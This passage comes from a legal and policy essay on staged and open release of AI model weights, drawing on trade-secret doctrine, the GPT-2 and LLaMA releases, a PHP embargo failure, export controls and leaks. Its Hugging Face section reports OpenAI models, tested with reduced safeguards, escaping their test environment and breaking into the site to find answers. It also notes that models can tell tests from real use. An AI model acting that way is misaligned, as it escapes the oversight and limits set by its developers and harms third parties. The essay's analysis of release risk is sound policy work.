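People can run weights without understanding them, and even the developer doesn't fully understand them. A lawyer whose letter has leaked can reread it to see what the other side has learned, but a developer has to test its model to find out what it has disclosed, and the tests may miss something. This makes the harm from disclosing weights harder to estimate when a judge or the developer has to decide quickly.

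Copies of weights are also harder to recognise than copies of a letter. Users can fine-tune a model, merge it with another or store its numbers less precisely, and each change produces a different file. A hosting site that searched only for exact copies would miss the altered versions.

Very large models are easier to control in one respect because of the hardware they need. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, noted in 2024 that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well takedown requests and other legal measures can work. A court can identify the companies that own these data centres, and many of the centres are in countries where it can enforce an order.

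Data centres are a useful point of control for the largest models but not for small ones, because large models need far more memory. A model with a trillion weights needs about 2,000 gigabytes if each weight takes two bytes, or 500 gigabytes if users compress each to half a byte. Even the compressed version needs seven specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 10 billion weights, compressed in the same way, needs about 5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Distillation can weaken this control by transferring some of a large model's abilities to a small one.

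The developer also needs a legal basis for making the data centre act. If thieves run stolen weights on rented machines, the developer can tell the company that owns the machines about the theft and ask a court for an order. After an open release, the developer has no trade secret to enforce, and may have neither copyright in the weights nor a contract with the company covering them. The company could still turn the customer away under its own terms, but the developer could not force it to without one of these rights.

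## What the doctrines suggest for staged release

A developer that has published its weights may have no enforceable right to stop others from using them. Its most useful choices come earlier, when it decides who gets which kind of access and in what order. No court has ruled on how to stage the release of a model, but judges and lawyers have often had to let outsiders examine information while keeping it confidential, and some of their methods would work for weights.

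### The last step a developer can take back

Source-code inspection, in which the other side's experts read a program on its owner's computer, suggests a step between access through an interface and handing out copies. Adding it gives five steps:

| Step | What outsiders get | How the developer can reverse it | What stays outside anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Stop running the model | Nothing, unless someone steals the weights |
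| Interface | The model's answers | Close accounts or withdraw the model | Saved answers, including any used for distillation |
| Inspection | A chance to examine and alter the model on the developer's machines | End the sessions | What the inspectors learned |
| Gated copies | A complete copy, on terms | Demand deletion and trust the recipients | Any copy that someone kept or passed on |
| Open download | A complete copy, for anyone | Stop its own distribution | Every copy already downloaded |

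After the developer closes an interface or ends an inspection, nobody outside can run the model. Once it releases the first gated copy, it can no longer be certain of that. It can sue a recipient who refuses to delete the weights, but it can't see whether the others have deleted theirs, and a single recipient can pass the weights to everyone else.

Suppose each recipient independently has a 99% chance of keeping its copy safe. With 50 recipients, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. With 500, it is less than 1%, and each recipient would have to be 99.9% reliable to raise it to about 61%. Nobody knows the real rates, and recipients who use the same insecure software would not fail independently. Still, each recipient must be much more reliable when there are many of them to have the same chance of keeping every copy safe.

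Under trade secret law, disclosure becomes irreversible later. An owner can share a secret in confidence without losing protection, so a developer that has given out 500 copies under confidentiality agreements is still protected until the weights become generally known. In practice, inspection is the last step the developer can reverse without anyone's cooperation, even though its lawyers could reasonably describe gated access as reversible. The developer should therefore do its most careful testing before the first copy leaves, rather than saving it for the public download.

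### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. The company feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media, so it published a small version with 124 million weights and held back three larger ones. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, in November.

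Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported what OpenAI learned in those nine months. Its staff watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, but they did so less by mid-May and showed little technical understanding. Some discussed using the model for spam and phishing, though OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had begun writing the code for this. Other people used the smaller versions to complete code and correct grammar.

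OpenAI also let four research institutions study the model. Some signed a non-commercial agreement and received a copy, some used a secure interface to the larger versions, and some may have had both. Researchers at Cornell found that each successive increase in size made less difference to whether people could detect the model's text. A centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2 and how to detect such use. In May OpenAI had also published sample outputs from all four sizes, so that other researchers could build detectors before the larger models came out.

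OpenAI staged GPT-2's release mainly by model size. It could not take back a version once it was public, but it could still decide whether to publish the next one. This works only if the smaller model is a fair guide to the larger, which may have abilities the smaller one lacks entirely. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not easily monitor state-backed groups, which were the most able to misuse the model. Their findings are decent evidence that amateurs were not rushing to misuse GPT-2, but little evidence about anyone more capable.

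Replication by others also limited how long OpenAI could hold back the full GPT-2 model. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but, after talking to researchers, decided not to publish his version. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. OpenAI's staff accepted that motivated people could reproduce the results whether or not the company released the full model.

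### LLaMA and the approved researchers

Meta initially restricted access to LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. From February 24, 2023, researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations could apply for copies if they accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, a 4chan user posted a link to the entire package on BitTorrent, where downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central host to shut down. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, people soon had the 13-billion-weight model running on a laptop and the largest on a single data-centre chip.

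On March 20, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a takedown notice for a project called llama-dl. Meta had looked at some of the project's forks (copies made by other users) and said it believed most or all of them infringed its rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. The notice could not remove the torrent or the copies on people's own machines. It also relied on copyright, which may not cover weights at all.

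On June 6, 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They called the leak predictable and said Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered an API or "a more limited sandbox" (a closed environment on Meta's own machines) instead of giving out copies. In July Meta released Llama 2, the successor, for open download.

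The senators' criticism resembles Judge Subramanian's reasoning in *McDermott*, where he judged Arena's precautions by the risks it could have foreseen. A leak was foreseeable because Meta was sending complete copies to many applicants. Meta had also included its largest model in the first step, so after the leak it had no larger model left to hold back. OpenAI, by contrast, had kept its largest model from the public until the last stage and dealt with only four partners, after long negotiations with each.

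It is less clear how much harm the leak did. The senators' own examples were fairly mild: people had used LLaMA to automate Tinder conversations, and Stanford researchers had built a chatbot, Alpaca, that gave out wrong information. Meta is unlikely to have considered the spread of such models a disaster, since it published the next one itself. The terms still restrained people who respected them. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, although anyone on 4chan could get the underlying LLaMA model.

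Stability AI had a similar experience in 2022 with its image generator, Stable Diffusion. It offered a hosted version first and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Solaiman, who also led the GPT-2 report, described the case in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) and noted that substantial research on a model's effects on society generally takes weeks, months or even years, so neither company had time to learn much before its weights leaked.

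### How the PHP embargo failed

A recent software embargo shows in much more detail than the LLaMA leak where a shared secret gets out. Security researchers who find a serious flaw often keep it secret until a fix is ready, so that users can update before attackers learn how to exploit it. Everyone who needs to know in advance, including the companies that package the software for others, promises to keep quiet until an agreed time.

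PHP is a programming language that runs on more than 70% of websites, by some estimates. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes two critical flaws that could let a stranger run code on a server. The security firm Calif reported them on August 11, 2026, and OpenAI and two other companies also found them. The embargo on disclosing them held for about ten weeks, then broke down in two days, as Greig (2026) recounts in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

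Rumours appeared on social media around October 19. Calif published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. A forum user who broke the embargo said they had not known about any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Poireault (2026) reported in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* that details were out a day before the scheduled disclosure. Then Chainguard, a software distributor that had received the fix in advance, shipped it to its users early on October 21, before the official release. An attacker could now find the flaws by comparing the fixed program with the old one, while everyone else was still waiting for the fix.

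Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said reports of attacks had justified shipping early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, replied that the reports did not hold up. The evidence is mixed. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to October 17, but the foundation had examined several of the attack programs circulating on October 20 and found that none worked.

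In its announcement, PHP's security team had reserved the right to release early if details became public or if there was evidence of "active exploitation" (quoted in Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). Lorenc relied on much the same condition, but the PHP team had reserved the decision for itself, and Chainguard made it alone.

At first the failure seemed to do less damage than people had feared. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October 22, the day after the release, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked.

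This embargo ended without any theft, after one company made a mistake, one person did not know the rules and another company decided the rules no longer applied. Recipients of a gated model could fail in the same ways, with worse consequences. An embargo on a flaw only has to last until users install the fix, after which knowing about the flaw is of little use against them. No comparable update protects the public from a leaked model, so access to dangerous weights has to stay restricted for as long as they remain dangerous.

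### What to arrange before each step

The developer should settle the terms of access before anyone gets the weights. Amazon could not use a later non-waiver order to recover documents it had already given the FTC, and Windstream lost its privilege because its brief email agreement left unclear whether carelessness mattered. An agreement for gated weights should specify who in the recipient's organisation may use the copy, where they may keep it, when they must delete it and how quickly they must report a loss. If the weights will still be secret after a year, the agreement should not lapse then, as the confidentiality clause in *ECT* did. Negotiating these terms takes time, but OpenAI published a generic version of its GPT-2 agreement that others can adapt. The recipients' staff also have to know the terms, or they may break them unknowingly, as the PHP forum user did.

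Where possible, outsiders should inspect the weights without possessing them. This follows the model order for source code in northern California, but inspectors of weights can do more than read them. They can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, then test what it will do. Tse and colleagues regard such worst-case tests as a necessary step before open release and say that auditors need full access to the weights for them. The developer can give that access on its own machines, but it has to supply the computing power, and the auditors depend on its equipment. When newspapers' lawyers worked on OpenAI's machines, they lost their search results.

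Some researchers will still need a copy of the weights, perhaps because their own data cannot leave a hospital. *Beyond the Binary* cites dbGaP and the UK Biobank as examples of how to give them access. Both are collections of biomedical data open only to trusted researchers, who must meet security standards.

The developer should mark every copy it gives out. A confidentiality notice in the files warns any stranger who receives them. Trade secret law offers good remedies against a person who breaks a confidence, but the owner has to find that person, so the developer could also give each recipient a slightly different watermark, a hidden pattern of small changes to the weights. Tse and colleagues say that watermarks can identify a copy even after someone has modified it, but that people can defeat them with some effort. Two recipients who compared their copies could probably find where they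 differ. Tracing a leak doesn't undo it, so marks are useful mainly because they make recipients careful beforehand.

Before each step, the developer should also write down which findings would stop it. Bray recommended milestones for judges, who may be reluctant to abandon a prediction. A company that has announced a launch date has at least as much reason to explain away a bad result. It might commit to stopping if testers who strip out the safeguards get much more help with an attack than existing models give, or if a gated copy leaks. OpenAI said only that examples of misuse would affect the timing of its GPT-2 releases, which left it free to decide later what counted. The quarrel over Chainguard shows that the developer should also name the person who decides whether the condition has been met. If the tests are unfinished on the planned date, the step should wait, although how long a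 delay is worthwhile is a separate calculation.

### The November 2026 framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse et al., November 2026) is the fullest current guidance. It sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model openly if the risk remains broadly acceptable after someone has removed its safeguards. A yellow-zone model needs a restricted or staged release. For a red-zone model, the developer suspends release and evaluates the model again.

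Several of the framework's recommendations match the legal rules. Developers should retest the affected parts of a model whenever its training, tools or form of release changes materially, so passing tests behind an API is not enough to decide whether to release the weights. The framework also sets a lower threshold for treating a model as dangerous if it is open rather than hosted.

Z.AI, which helped write the framework, had followed a similar order that summer with its GLM-5.3 model. The company says that, because of the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened an API. It says it published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations, which means it did its testing while it could still decide to withhold the weights.

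The framework is weaker on when a release becomes irreversible. It treats gated downloads as an intermediate option, alongside API hosting and access for vetted researchers. Tse and colleagues are right that controlled downloads avoid the full risk of an open release, as long as nobody leaks a copy. After the LLaMA leak, a developer should plan for that possibility. A yellow-zone model that would be unacceptable in public hands should therefore stay on the developer's machines, however trustworthy the recipients seem. *Beyond the Binary* comes close to the same mistake. It would offer verified downloads for frontier models that exceed safety thresholds but have clear scientific value, and reserve sandboxes for broader, lower-risk experiments. Sandboxes seem safer for the most dangerous models.

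The framework sets its thresholds through a holistic judgment of four things: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Courts balanced the *Lois Sportswear* factors in a similar way before Rule 502(b) made each element a separate requirement. A developer making such a judgment could discount a worrying test result by being optimistic about society's defences. The framework limits this with red lines, outcomes it treats as unacceptable. But for an irreversible decision, a few tests that the model must pass individually would be easier to check and harder to argue around.

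### Who gets in, and what they find

Gating gives the developer a lot of power over its critics. The developer can admit friendly researchers from well-known institutions and leave out the rest, and those it admits may soften their findings for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to decide who gets early access during a staged release. The source-code order used in litigation offers some support for this, since it lets a party propose its own experts to read its opponent's program, and the owner cannot simply substitute friendlier ones. But a court enforces that order, whereas a board would depend on the developer's consent unless a legislature gave it authority. A board would also do little for people who want to use the model rather than study it, such as a small team adapting it to a language that large companies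 neglect.

Another drawback is that fewer people look for flaws. The PHP case is good evidence for this objection. An audit found one of the two flaws in 2024, but the small security team could not agree on a fix and did not know how an attacker could use the flaw to run code. Work stalled repeatedly until outside researchers demonstrated the danger in August 2026. A closed group of testers could get stuck similarly with a model. Even so, the outside researchers reported the PHP flaws privately, and the foundation could fix them for everyone who updated. If thousands of people find a flaw in a model after open release, some will have copies that they prefer not to fix. It makes sense for the developer to admit as many inspectors as it can supervise, and to set a date for deciding on the next step so that a temporary restriction does not become permanent by neglect.

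Testers may also behave quite unlike later users. If one user in 10,000 would seriously misuse a model, a random group of 100 testers has about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a million downloads would reach about 100 of them. Vetting testers widens this gap, because it is meant to keep such people out. Developers can learn how the wider public behaves by offering the model through an API, and they can learn from abuse of comparable hosted models, but API customers can't do everything that someone with the weights can. Tse and colleagues add that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a well-designed test may mislead.

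The best reply is to have testers stand in for the people missing from the early stages, with the skills and computing power of a well-resourced attacker. Testers can then find out what the model makes possible before anyone else tries it, but not how many people will want to try. A developer that gives the public only an interface won't learn how many people would want to try it with the weights either.

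## What the doctrines suggest for the decision to publish weights

An open-weight release is a deliberate disclosure, so the developer cannot rely on the rules that forgive accidental disclosure. Amazon could not get back the documents it had chosen to give the FTC before the lawsuit, and Arkeyo lost its trade secret claim because it had put its own software online. A developer that regrets a release a month later is in much the same position, and it also doesn't know whom to ask for the files. Its best protection is to decide carefully beforehand whether to release the weights and how long to wait.

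### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to build on a piece of wild land. Building cannot be undone, but someone who waits can still build later, after learning more about what each choice is worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits omits option value, which is the value of being able to decide later with better information. This omission makes building look better than it is, even to someone with no particular dislike of risk.

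A two-period model shows how this applies to weights. In the model, a developer does not know whether its AI system is safe or dangerous.

- p is the probability that the system is dangerous.
- b is the benefit of open release in each period if the system is safe.
- L is the loss if the developer publishes a dangerous system.
- d is the probability that one period of waiting would reveal the danger, if there is any. Waiting never produces a false alarm.

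Releasing now is worth (1 − p) × 2b − p × L. Waiting one period, then releasing unless a danger has come to light, is worth (1 − p) × b − p × (1 − d) × L. Waiting is therefore better than releasing now when

p × d × L > (1 − p) × b

The left side is the expected loss that waiting prevents, and the right side is the expected benefit that waiting gives up. This is Posner's injunction formula with d added, because a judge who grants a preliminary injunction is waiting for a trial that will decide who is right, but a developer cannot assume that its tests will settle the question.

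Suppose p is 0.05 and b is 10. The table shows the results for different losses and different chances of detecting the danger. Never releasing the weights is worth zero.

| L | d | Release now | Wait one period | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 4 | 9.5 | Wait |
| 300 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | Release now |
| 150 | 1 | 11.5 | 9.5 | Release now |
| 600 | 0.5 | −11 | −5.5 | Keep the weights private |

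With a loss of 300, waiting for a perfect test is worth more than twice as much as releasing now. If the test would catch the danger only half the time, releasing now is better, because a developer who waits gives up a period of benefits and, if the system is dangerous, still has an even chance of publishing it. Waiting is better only if the test would catch the danger at least about 63% of the time. In the last row, waiting is better than releasing now, but the developer should do neither.

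Delaying release is worthwhile only if the developer learns something in the meantime or the delay helps in another way, such as giving software companies time to fix flaws that the system could find. A company that holds its weights for six months without testing them loses the benefits of releasing them earlier and learns nothing.

A developer can also reduce the loss from waiting by offering hosted access in the meantime. Suppose an API supplies 60% of the benefit during the first period, and the developer can stop any misuse of it. The loss from waiting then falls from 9.5 to 3.8. Even the test that works half the time is now worth waiting for, because waiting is worth 7.7, compared with 4 for releasing at once.

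### Who supplies the numbers

Nobody can measure p or L for a new frontier system, yet the decision depends heavily on both. In the table, halving the loss reverses the decision even when the test is perfect. People who disagree about open weights often assume very different inputs.

Developers also have reasons to choose convenient values. A company that publishes weights gains customers and reputation, while strangers would suffer most of the loss, so it may publish too early if it counts only its own gains and losses. A company that earns its money from hosted access has a reason to overstate the loss, L, because a large L gives it a respectable justification for keeping its weights private.

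If L can be made large enough, it outweighs everything else. The government's case against *The Progressive* had the same weakness, and the answer judges found there also works here: anyone who relies on a catastrophic loss should have to explain how this particular release would cause it.

The value of d is no easier to establish. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger telling the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The two-period model assumes the same. A clean result from a test with d = 0.5 lowers the probability of danger from 5% to about 2.6%, which is useful but not very reassuring if the possible loss is very large. Zhang also reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently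 rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, after testing what they could do for someone who tampered with them. One test covered troubleshooting and tacit knowledge in biology, which is practical know-how that people usually learn in a laboratory rather than from a textbook. According to Zhang, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed about as well. The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

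OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss could add to the biological capabilities available to people who might misuse them, and released the model anyway. Its test results support that decision if gpt-oss is compared with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which anyone could already download. They support it much less if gpt-oss is compared with OpenAI's own closed model, because the release gave everyone a model that scored nearly as well without the monitoring and filters that a hosted service can have. A test score also doesn't show how much a model would help a real attacker, who would still need materials, equipment and time.

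### What one more release adds

The comparison with other open models is an estimate of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues also compare open models with closed ones and with existing technology such as web search. They argue that showing a model could help a criminal does not establish marginal risk, since a search engine could help too.

Courts reason similarly about information that is already public. The California Court of Appeal would not restrain Andrew Bunner from posting a program anyone could get elsewhere, and the House of Lords let newspapers report on *Spycatcher* once the book was on sale abroad. In both cases the judges asked what harm the defendant's own publication would add. A developer can likewise count only the extra loss from its own release as L.

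But the same reasoning applies to b. If an equally good open model is already available, people can use it for good purposes as well as bad, so a second model adds less benefit too. If both L and b fall by 90%, the comparison between waiting and releasing comes out the same, with less at stake. Marginal risk is a good argument for publishing when existing models already supply most of the potential harm but not most of the benefit. A strong candidate would be a model that is the first to work well in a neglected language but is no more capable in biology than its predecessors.

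The form of access also matters. In *PJS*, the UK Supreme Court thought that front-page coverage would do the entertainer further harm, even though anyone could find his name online. Similarly, an ability that people can use only through a monitored interface is not "already available" in the sense that a downloadable file is. A developer that uses the best closed model as its baseline will therefore underestimate what its release would add.

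### How small steps add up

The analogy with the court cases fails in one important way, because new models are usually somewhat more capable than the old ones, and each becomes part of the baseline against which the next is compared. Every copy of DeCSS contained the same program, so the public learned nothing new from the thousandth copy.

Suppose every developer publishes a model only if it is at most 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one already available. After fifteen releases, the best available model could be about twice as useful to an attacker as the best one at the start (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.1). This can happen even though every developer followed the rule and can truthfully say that its own release made little difference.

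A fixed baseline would make this visible. A developer could compare its model with what was available two years ago as well as today, and explain any large gap. This would work better for a regulator than for a single company, which cannot control what its rivals publish and may gain little safety by holding back alone. Even a regulator would need agreed measurements, and Zhang notes that shared baselines are often hard to establish, but an increase that is hard to measure could still be large.

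### The case for openness

The benefits of releasing weights deserve as much attention as the loss. Open weights let outside researchers, auditors and journalists examine a system without its developer's permission. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the groups most likely to suffer from these systems are often underrepresented among developers, and have repeatedly noticed problems with digital technology that its makers missed. Some research also needs a model without safety filters. One research team wanted to simulate online behavior, including toxic comments, which most closed models would refuse to write.

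Open release also lets more people decide what a model should and should not do. A closed developer sets those limits for all its customers, whereas someone with the weights can change the limits to suit another language, profession or community. This is a benefit but also a risk, because people can remove safeguards too.

Open weights also support competition and resilience. Companies can build products on an open model without paying a rival for every request. If they depend on many different models, a single flaw is also less likely to affect everyone. Kapoor and colleagues compare the risk of a shared flaw to the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which threatened a huge number of computers because so many used Intel and ARM processors. They concede that weights alone do not let researchers trace a bias to its source in the training data, and that open developers see less of how people use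 their models, which makes the models harder to improve.

A business running an open model on its own computers would not have lost access the way Anthropic's customers suddenly lost access to two closed models in June 2026. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. On July 1, Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that the government was lifting the controls.

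### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best recent evidence for open weights comes from a July 2026 incident in which an autonomous AI system broke into the hosting site Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on a company machine, then stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.

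Hugging Face wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading closed models through their APIs. The analysis required sending them real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the records never left the company's systems.

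A few days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Keeping the weights closed had not prevented the attack or the damage, and an open model had helped with the cleanup.

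This episode is strong evidence that defenders should have a capable model they can run themselves. It is weaker evidence for publishing the next, more powerful model, because GLM-5.2 was already available and worked well enough. A new release would add only what it let defenders do that GLM-5.2 could not. Providers could also solve part of the problem by giving verified security teams access with fewer restrictions, although a company under attack might not have time to apply. Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

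One incident also doesn't show whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Zhang observes that an attacker needs one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them, and cites an early poll of experts suggesting that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

### Export rules and published technology

Governments have come closest to regulating the release of weights through export controls. American controls have long excluded most published software and technology. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls within the Commerce Department, added one for the weights of certain advanced closed models.

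The control initially applied to models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open ones were exempt. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that the drafters considered how easily weights can be transferred. Foreign-made weights within the rule stayed covered after being fine-tuned or compressed, and cloud companies had to watch for customers who might train a controlled model and send it abroad.

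The exemption for weaker closed models wrote the idea of marginal risk into law. There was little point in guarding a closed model if foreigners could download a better open one. But every improvement in open models, however small, would also loosen the controls on closed ones, whether or not anyone had judged the result safe.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule, Commerce announced that it would not enforce it. A year later GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed the category for model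 weights.

An exemption for all open weights goes further than the court decisions justify. Judges decline to suppress public information because an order would achieve nothing, and that reasoning applies to a model only after its weights have been published. Under the 2025 rule, a developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign company, yet it could have published them worldwide without one. There are other reasons not to restrict publication, such as free speech and scientific exchange.

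The June order to Anthropic made the position even stranger. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau has long treated offering software for download abroad as an export. Letting foreigners use software on an American server did not count as an export, so long as they could not download it or receive any code. That distinction makes sense for weights, because a developer loses control of them once they are downloaded. The June order instead restricted two hosted models, which Anthropic was able to switch off and did, while open weights remained exempt.

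Under the EU AI Act, developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from two of the four main duties on general-purpose models, according to ComplexDiscovery. They must still adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The amount of computation used in training is a crude measure of danger, but ending the exemption for the most powerful models makes more sense than applying it to all models.

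### The American dispute of 2026

Open weights became a national political issue in the United States in July 2026. On July 16 Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights that independent evaluators placed near Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. Six days later Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot had already denied distillation, and several researchers doubted that the company had had enough time to distill Fable on the alleged scale. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the administration was weighing a ban on open-source models.

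On July 24 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations responded with a public letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. A few days later ComplexDiscovery counted 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic or Amazon. Many had a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that run open models, and Meta publishes weights. Moonshot put the full K3 weights online on July 27, while the argument continued.

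Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He rejected the claim that openness reliably favours defenders. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports, action against industrial-scale distillation, and safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Anthropic sells hosted access, so it has an interest too. But his position on testing is compatible with most of the letter, and the narrower disagreement is over whether developers should have to test before publishing.

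An executive order signed on June 2 gave the administration an obvious way to provide for that. It created a voluntary programme under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported in August that the finished review framework apparently left out open-weight models. The White House had still not published the framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*), so outsiders cannot check this. If Tech Brew's report is right, the exemption is the wrong way round, because the government would get time to examine models that companies can withdraw but not open-weight models, which they can't.

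A piece in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably couldn't slow China and would push governments, universities and startups in other countries towards Chinese models. That is a good objection to a ban, which would sacrifice most of b while removing only part of L, but a much weaker objection to a 30-day test. A piece in Tech Policy Press takes what seems the better position, that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that they should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk.

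By autumn, little had come of the threats. In October, Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that distillation had not led the government to put any Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List, its list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions. He expected technical defences and procurement bans instead. In early November, Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, was still asking what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The export rule published later that month tightened access to chips and rented computing power but removed the only control written specifically for weights.

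A ban would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. No court has decided whether weights are speech, but Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. If weights are speech, an order against publishing them would look like a prior restraint, and the government would have to prove a direct and immediate harm, which it may be unable to do with its own tests. A developer can choose to wait without getting permission or proving anything in court.

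## What the doctrines suggest after a leak of weights

A developer whose weights leak has not chosen to give up its trade secret, so it has better legal claims than one that published on purpose, but it has little time to use them. There is no known court ruling on stolen weights. The most useful recent example is Anthropic's accidental publication of the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, in March 2026. The leak exposed no weights, but it shows how quickly a valuable secret spreads and how far takedown notices can contain it.

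### The Claude Code leak

Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends work to models on remote servers. It chooses the instructions and background the model receives and the tools it may use. Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry for software packages, in a form that people can barely read. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released a version that included a source map, a debugging file that connects the distributed program to the original code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive of the full source on Anthropic's own cloud storage. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) reports 512,000 lines of code in 1,906 files.

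The security company Trend Micro traces the leak to a packaging error. Anthropic's build software produced source maps by default, and the list of files to exclude from the package did not include them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, quotes Anthropic's statement that this was "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". An early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025, so the second leak was plainly foreseeable, which makes it hard to excuse under Judge Subramanian's reasoning in *McDermott*. The check that Hume wanted in *Straub*, looking at the contents of a file before sending it, would probably have caught the source map of almost 60 megabytes.

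Anthropic's own mistake also weakened its claims against people who copied the code. They had downloaded it through the same channel as every customer, and The Innovation Attorney argues that this was not an improper means of acquiring a secret. A developer whose weights were stolen would have stronger claims, because the thief would have hacked into a computer or broken a promise to keep the weights secret. Anyone who knowingly accepted a copy could also be liable.

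### One notice and 8,100 repositories

The researcher Chaofan Shou posted about the file on X early that morning, and within hours developers had copied the code across GitHub, the main site for sharing software. Anthropic sent a takedown notice, which is a quick remedy because it does not require a judge. The copyright owner tells the host what to remove, and a host that complies promptly avoids liability for its users' infringement.

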